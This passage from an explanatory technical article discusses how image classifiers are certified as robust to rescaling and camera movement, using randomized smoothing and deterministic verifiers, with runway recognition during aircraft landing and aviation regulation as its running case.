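The range is 0.12 to 2.58 for p = 0.99 and 0.86 to 1.15 for p = 0.6. When p is high, it extends proportionally much further towards small factors than towards large ones.

These ranges are much wider than the 0.79 to 1.26 in the first example, but the random factors are also far more spread out, with one in ten below 0.39 and one in ten above 1.82. A network that correctly labels 99 per cent of copies rescaled by these factors already handles extreme changes in scale.

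Muravev and Petiushko tested the method on gamma correction, which adjusts brightness by raising each pixel value to a power. When one correction follows another, their powers multiply exactly, until the software rounds the pixels to 256 levels. Rounding alone significantly lowered certified accuracy. The limit on the rounding error was 0.18 for powers from 0.86 to 1.15, so they had to add an inner layer of noise smoothing, following Fischer and colleagues, which left fewer samples for the powers.

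They then turned to resampling loss, but the average error on CIFAR-10 images was too large for noise smoothing to handle with satisfactory accuracy. Fischer and colleagues had reduced a similar problem with rotations by darkening the corners of the image and filtering out fine detail. Muravev and Petiushko found that resampling loss remained a problem even on high-resolution images such as those in ImageNet.

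The error is large even in the earlier four-pixel example, where halving and enlarging turned 0, 200, 40, 80 into 100, 90, 70, 60. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this change has a norm of 0.60. The noise that Muravev and Petiushko chose for gamma correction, with σ = 0.25, gives a radius of 0.58 for the entire image at p = 0.99, so the error in just four high-contrast pixels can exceed it.

Smoothing over the scale factor can't help when an image is shrunk and then enlarged back to its original size. For an ideal image, enlarging would exactly reverse shrinking, so the change is all interpolation error, and the noise layer has to cover all of it.

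Shrinking an image first causes more interpolation error than enlarging it first, so Muravev and Petiushko suggest skewed distributions for scaling, such as the Rayleigh, which give more weight to small factors. They note that the grid method of *TSS* could handle the interpolation error but can't use this asymmetry, because it doesn't draw scale factors at random.

### Probabilistic or deterministic guarantees?

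One objection to smoothing is that a certificate with an error probability isn't a proof about the particular image. The usual reply is that the user sets that probability in advance and can make it very small. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 copies that all receive the same label, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certified scale factor only from 1.38 to 1.35.

If each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being false, a test on 500 images should produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average, which hardly affects certified accuracy. This bound holds only if the user doesn't rerun a failed test with new random copies until it succeeds. A deterministic certificate doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on correct arithmetic, and the computers that run verifiers round numbers.

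The amount of computation is a harder objection to answer. Certifying one ImageNet photograph in *TSS* took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the 500 photographs would take about a week. Even to classify a picture without certifying it, the smoothed classifier has to run the network on many copies of the picture, whereas a deterministic certificate applies to a network that runs once.

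Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture. A deeper network makes each run slower but does not loosen the bounds. This is why smoothing worked on ImageNet when deterministic methods could not. *TSS* describes linear bounds as loose and computationally intensive, and reports that DeepG was too slow and needed too much memory for ImageNet. For scaling factors from 0.7 to 1.3, with roughly 1,000 seconds per image, DeepG certified 85.0 per cent of MNIST digits but no CIFAR-10 photographs.

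That comparison favours smoothing, because DeepG ran on networks supplied with its code that were not trained for such a wide range. It also predates faster deterministic tools such as Super-DeepG, which certified 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs against changes of up to 1 per cent either way, in about 0.2 seconds each. Smoothing certified 58.8 per cent in 42 seconds each, but over a range thirty times as wide and on a different network and sample of photographs.

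Smoothing and deterministic methods both lose clean accuracy on difficult images. Smoothing requires a network that can classify heavily noised images, which reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.4 to 50.8 per cent. Deterministic methods often rely on certified training, which usually lowers clean accuracy too. The deterministic tools now offer a stronger guarantee with less computation for small images and scale changes of a few per cent. All the published certificates described here for photographs of ordinary size and scale changes of 30 per cent come from smoothing.

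## What does a scaling certificate establish in a safety-critical system?

A scaling certificate establishes that a classifier correctly labels one particular image and every rescaled version of it within a stated range. Before relying on the classifier to recognise runways during an aircraft's landing, an engineer also needs to know how it handles untested images and how much real views of a runway differ from rescaled images.

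### A runway between 6 km and 1 km away

As an aircraft flies from 6 km to 1 km from a runway, the near end of the runway becomes six times as wide in the camera's picture. A certificate for scale factors from 0.98 to 1.02 covers sizes up to a ratio of 1.02/0.98, so the number of certificates needed to span the approach is

ln 6 / ln(1.02/0.98) = 44.8

or 45 in practice. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft passes through all 45 ranges in 71 seconds.

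Each certificate has to start from a picture taken at roughly the right distance, because enlarging a distant view adds no detail. If a camera has a 53-degree field of view and takes pictures 1,000 pixels wide, a runway 45 metres wide measures 7.5 pixels across at 6 km and 45 pixels at 1 km.

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes a published dataset of suitable pictures. Most are synthetic views of runways during approach and landing, and the rest are hand-labelled pictures from real landing footage. The program that generates the synthetic views calculates the runway's corner positions from geometry. *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the data to hundreds of major airports with several runways. It also narrows the cone of approach paths and marks whether each picture lies within the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed for.

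Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG with LARD runways in mind, but the scaling results described earlier are for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are at most 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking the whole 1,000-pixel view to that width would leave the runway half a pixel wide at 6 km, so a real system would probably have to crop the image around the runway first.

The runway's shape in the image also changes during the approach. Suppose the runway is 3 km long and the aircraft descends at 3 degrees towards its near end, with the camera level. The table gives the runway's dimensions in pixels.

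| View | Width of near end | Width of far end | Height in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real view from 6 km | 7.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Real view from 1 km | 45 | 11.3 | 39.3 |
| View from 6 km, enlarged sixfold | 45 | 30 | 105 |

Content scaling gives the near end of the runway the right width but makes the runway more than two and a half times too tall. The distance to the far end falls only from 9 km to 4 km, so the far end's width in the image grows only by a factor of 2.25.

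Even a single certificate doesn't quite match the real change. When the aircraft flies from 1,000 metres to 980, the near end becomes 2 per cent wider and the height grows from 39.3 to 39.5 pixels, but scaling the content by 1.02 would make the height 40.1 pixels. The proof therefore covers images close to the real view, but it does not guarantee anything about the real view itself.

### What lies outside the proof

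The 45 certificates would apply to one runway in one lighting condition, with the aircraft exactly on its planned path. Six numbers describe a camera's pose, three for position and three for orientation. If an engineer divided distance into 45 ranges and each of the other five numbers into ten, a complete set for that runway would contain 4.5 million certificates, and covering other weather or times of day would require more.

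Content scaling also moves everything in the picture together. In a real approach, nearby objects move across the picture faster than distant ones, so a hangar can hide part of the runway or reveal it. The scaling formula also leaves out spray on the lens, motion blur and changes in exposure. The proof doesn't cover the software that resizes the camera's picture, which an attacker can exploit, unless the verifier treats that software as part of the network.

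A system in flight doesn't have the correct labels that researchers have in a test. Software could try to certify each new picture as it arrives, but a successful proof would show only that the classifier's answer stays the same when the picture is rescaled within a given range. A classifier that mistakes a straight road for a runway may make the same mistake at every scaling factor from 0.98 to 1.02.

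The proof may also apply to a different version of the network from the one that runs on the aircraft. Engineers often convert a trained network to another file format and use less precise arithmetic to suit the aircraft's hardware. Suppose a certificate shows that the correct class leads by at least 0.05, and the conversion changes each score by at most 0.02. The correct class still leads by at least 0.01. But the 0.02 limit has to hold for every image the certificate covers, and comparing the two versions on test images doesn't prove that.

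In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) expects developers to list the properties that a trained model must keep and to verify that conversion and optimisation have preserved them. EASA anticipates that this step will need specific verification methods, such as formal methods (mathematical proof techniques).

### Why 75 per cent is not a failure rate

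Super-DeepG certified 75 of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs for scaling of up to 1 per cent either way. If those photographs are a random sample, the share of all similar photographs that it would certify is probably between about 65 and 83 per cent. This result applies to a single network and verifier, tested on one kind of picture.

Of the other 25 photographs, the network misclassified 21 even before rescaling, and the remaining four may be robust even though this was not proved. Pictures taken in flight may be harder than those in the test, so a similar system in service could fail more than 25 per cent of the time. Successive pictures also resemble one another. If low sun makes one picture difficult, it probably affects the next hundred as well, so averaging over several pictures helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

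Even a perfect score would establish little about rare failures. If a verifier certified all of 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 similar pictures lack a certificate. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion pictures, all certified. Safety rules for large aircraft set a target of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers therefore combine a component with independent checks instead of relying on its test results alone to demonstrate such a rate.

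### When the answer should depend on size

A classifier should not be invariant to scale when size helps identify the object. For example, a taxiway half as wide as the runway beside it appears as wide from 1 km as the runway does from 2 km. If another instrument measures the distance, the width in pixels shows which of the two strips the aircraft is approaching. A classifier that ignored size could still use markings and surroundings, but it would lose this clue.

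A certificate for a narrow range of scales conflicts with the correct labels less often, but it can still do so near the boundary between classes. Suppose a runway counts as "usable for guidance" only if its near end is at least 10 pixels wide. At 9.9 pixels the correct answer is no, but after the picture is enlarged by 2 per cent it is yes. A classifier that follows the rule must change its answer, so it can't receive a certificate for that picture, and training that rewards certificates would push it towards the wrong answer. The proof should instead show that the answer changes at 10 pixels.

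The output of a detector or distance estimator should change whenever a picture is rescaled. As the runway grows in the picture, the box drawn around it should grow and the estimated distance should fall, so a proof that the output stays constant would show that the system fails. A proof of robustness for these systems would instead bound the error in the box or the distance over the whole range of scale factors.

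### Following the camera instead of the image

Some researchers replace the scaling formula with the geometry of a moving camera. Durand and colleagues do this for flat scenes such as road signs, markings and the ground. Two pictures of the same flat surface are related by a homography, which moves a point (u, v) to

u′ = (au + bv + c) / (gu + hv + k)

v′ = (du + ev + f) / (gu + hv + k)

The nine constants depend on the camera and its movement. Content scaling is the special case in which *a* and *e* equal the scale factor, *k* is 1 and the rest are zero. When *g* or *h* is not zero, the denominator varies across the picture, so some parts grow more than others.

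For a level camera above flat ground, a simple rule describes the effect of moving forward. Ground at a distance X becomes wider by a factor of

X / (X − m)

when the camera moves forward by *m* metres. If *m* is 20, the factor is 1.11 for ground 200 metres ahead and 1.005 for ground 4 km ahead. One movement therefore produces a whole range of scale factors within a single picture.

Durand and colleagues used these formulas to bound each pixel's value over a range of movements. They extended Batten and colleagues' method, whose bounds depend on how fast the source point can move. With a homography, this speed has no limit if the denominator reaches zero, but for a camera turning sideways that happened only at angles of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they tested.

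They then tried to certify 100 pictures from each of three datasets, using networks from the verification competition. The table gives the percentage they certified for two of the datasets.

| Camera movement | Effect on flat ground in the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, up to 1 m | Near ground grows more than distant ground | 50 | 21 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | Shear, with no change in width | 73 | 83 |
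| Vertical, up to 1 m | Change in height only | 53 | 24 |
| Roll, up to 5° | Rotation, with no change in size | 61 | 69 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | Vertical shift with perspective distortion | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | Sideways shift with perspective distortion | 25 | 7 |

Forward movement is the closest to a zoom, but Durand and colleagues stress that the match isn't exact. Pitch and yaw also slightly change an object's size in the picture. If a camera turns by 10 degrees, an object that was at the centre of the picture becomes about 3 per cent wider and 1.5 per cent taller, although its distance is the same.

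The third dataset, GTSRB, contains German traffic signs. Durand and colleagues certified none of these pictures for any movement, and 178 of the 600 attempts ran out of time. Replacing the black padding with mirrored picture content left the result unchanged, so the black padding was not the cause. On CIFAR-10, mirrored content had helped with small turns. Both kinds of padding fill the area beyond the frame with made-up content. A landing system could avoid much of this by recording a wider view than the network needs, so that real pixels fill the edges.

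Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to continue the approach or go around. The network had learned from LARD images without robustness training. They certified only 16 per cent of test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree.

These movements are far smaller than an aircraft's normal movements during an approach. With the 1,000-pixel camera, moving sideways by 10 centimetres shifts a runway 1 km away by a tenth of a pixel, whereas turning by 1 degree shifts it by 17 pixels. The two percentages show that the classifier lacks evidence of robustness even for movements this small, though we can't tell from them alone whether the other images were misclassified, had real failures or had unfinished proofs.

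The method assumes a flat scene, a camera with known lens distortion and nothing in front of the surface of interest. A runway is nearly flat, but its surroundings may not be. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues avoid assuming a flat scene by using randomized smoothing with a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of measured points. To simulate a new camera position, software projects the points into the image and keeps the nearest one wherever several overlap, so objects can hide one another. Durand and colleagues point out that this approach requires a point cloud of the scene. Its guarantee is also probabilistic.

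Deterministic proofs about such scenes are still limited to small problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that the MetaRoom benchmark described earlier uses 56-by-32-pixel images, convolutional networks with four or six layers in total, and a typical rotation range of 0.00025 degrees.

### From a stable label to a safe path

A label that stays constant under rescaling is only indirectly related to safety. A landing controller may change its command slightly when the runway looks larger and still land the aircraft safely. Safety depends on whether the aircraft can leave its permitted path.

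Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) bound the possible movements of a system that steers itself from pictures, in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They start with a range of possible states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees. Their method separates the picture into objects, uses DeepG to bound how each one can look over that range, and combines the results. If α is the share of a pixel that an object covers, the pixel's value is

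α · object + (1 − α) · background

For an object of brightness 0.2 on a white background, with α between 0.4 and 0.6, the pixel's brightness is between 0.52 and 0.68. Bound propagation then gives a range of control commands, and a model of the system's motion turns these into a range of next states. The method repeats the calculation from that range to cover later time steps.

The tests used three simple simulations: a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and an arm with two joints. Bounding the possible pictures for the two-jointed arm took 26 seconds at 100 by 100 pixels. The ranges of states grew looser with every step. They were generally looser at higher resolutions too, but each resolution had its own controller, which may explain part of the difference.

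Such a method could in principle prove that a landing aircraft stays within a safe corridor for a few seconds. But it needs an accurate model of the aircraft's motion and the appearance of everything in view. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use would require further guarantees linking the simulation to reality. They also describe NNLander-VeriF, which derives limits on the image directly from a range of camera poses but handles only one type of change to the view.

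*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also focuses on the actions of robots that steer by camera rather than on labels. It cites work by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff that bounds the camera pose estimated from a picture. For a landing aircraft, a bound on estimated position would be more useful than a proof that the label "runway" stays the same.

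### What regulators ask for

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to verify that a trained model is stable under small input changes across the whole operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions. It proposes test cases as evidence for both, including rare combinations of conditions, inputs from outside the domain and deliberately difficult inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they appear limited to "local evaluations", which is also the main limitation of a scaling certificate. It suggests using formal methods, for example, to search for inputs that fool the model and adding those inputs to the training data. The paper is guidance for future rules and doesn't require a formal proof of robustness to scaling.

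EASA also wants performance tests to cover every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. With 45 ranges of distance and ten ranges for each of the other five pose parameters, this takes at least 450 pictures, compared with 4.5 million certificates for the complete set. Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only under three conditions at once, such as a particular distance, height and sideways offset.

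Scalability is the main obstacle to requiring stronger guarantees. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint EASA and Collins Aerospace project on proving the robustness of machine-learning models, concluded that formal tools needed further development before they could handle high-dimensional models. Image classifiers are a typical example, since every pixel is an input.

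The rules are still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new version of its concept paper in June 2026, with ten weeks for public comment. The new version covers more AI techniques and adds advanced automation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and control of the training data among the evidence it expects, but does not mention formal proof.

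In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from learning AI, which adapts in operation. A certificate suits learned AI because it is valid only for the weights that the verifier analysed. If a system updated its weights in flight, each update would invalidate its certificates.

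The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help developers who choose to produce a proof, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to produce one.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. It does not prescribe a method or require formal proof. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

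The Act covers aircraft indirectly, through aviation law that its Article 108 amends. In 2025, EASA proposed specifications in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. The robustness duty for a runway classifier will therefore depend on how aviation rules implement that section, and the two dates don't determine when those rules will apply.

### Are certificates worth having?

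A scaling certificate is useful as part of a larger safety argument. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops such an argument for a system at the most demanding assurance level, which applies when a failure could be catastrophic. It breaks the claim that the system is safe into premises and collects evidence for each. A scaling certificate could support the premise that small changes in distance don't cause a false answer. Premises about fog, unfamiliar airports, faulty cameras and the pilot's role would need other evidence.

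Unlike tests, certificates can cover the gaps between tested distances. Suppose a test includes one picture for each of the 45 ranges. Near the end of the approach, neighbouring pictures are about 40 metres apart, and a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 17 frames between them. A proof that matched the aircraft's real movement would cover all of those frames.

A failed proof can also be useful. Durand and colleagues' runway results reveal a weakness that ordinary accuracy figures would not show, and they give developers a measure for comparing training methods. If a search within the same range finds a real failure, developers can add that image to the training set, as EASA suggests.

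Sceptics can reply that the proofs address a minor danger. Glare, rain or an unusual runway is probably a greater threat to a runway classifier than a 2 per cent change in size, and time spent on verification might be better spent collecting pictures of those conditions. Readers may also mistake "75 per cent certified" for a statement about safety. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning in aircraft with confidence, so even a regulator may find it hard to know how much weight to give such a figure.

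The sceptics are right about present certificates for landing, which are more useful for finding weaknesses during development than as evidence that an approach is safe. Scaling certificates use a formula that doesn't match how the image changes during an approach, while Durand and colleagues' more realistic proofs cover only very small movements. If each certificate covered 10 centimetres of travel, the flight from 6 km to 1 km would need 50,000 of them, and most attempts to certify 10 centimetres on the runway classifier failed. Certificates could become better evidence of safety if verifiers handled larger movements, or if training made networks robust enough to certify over them.
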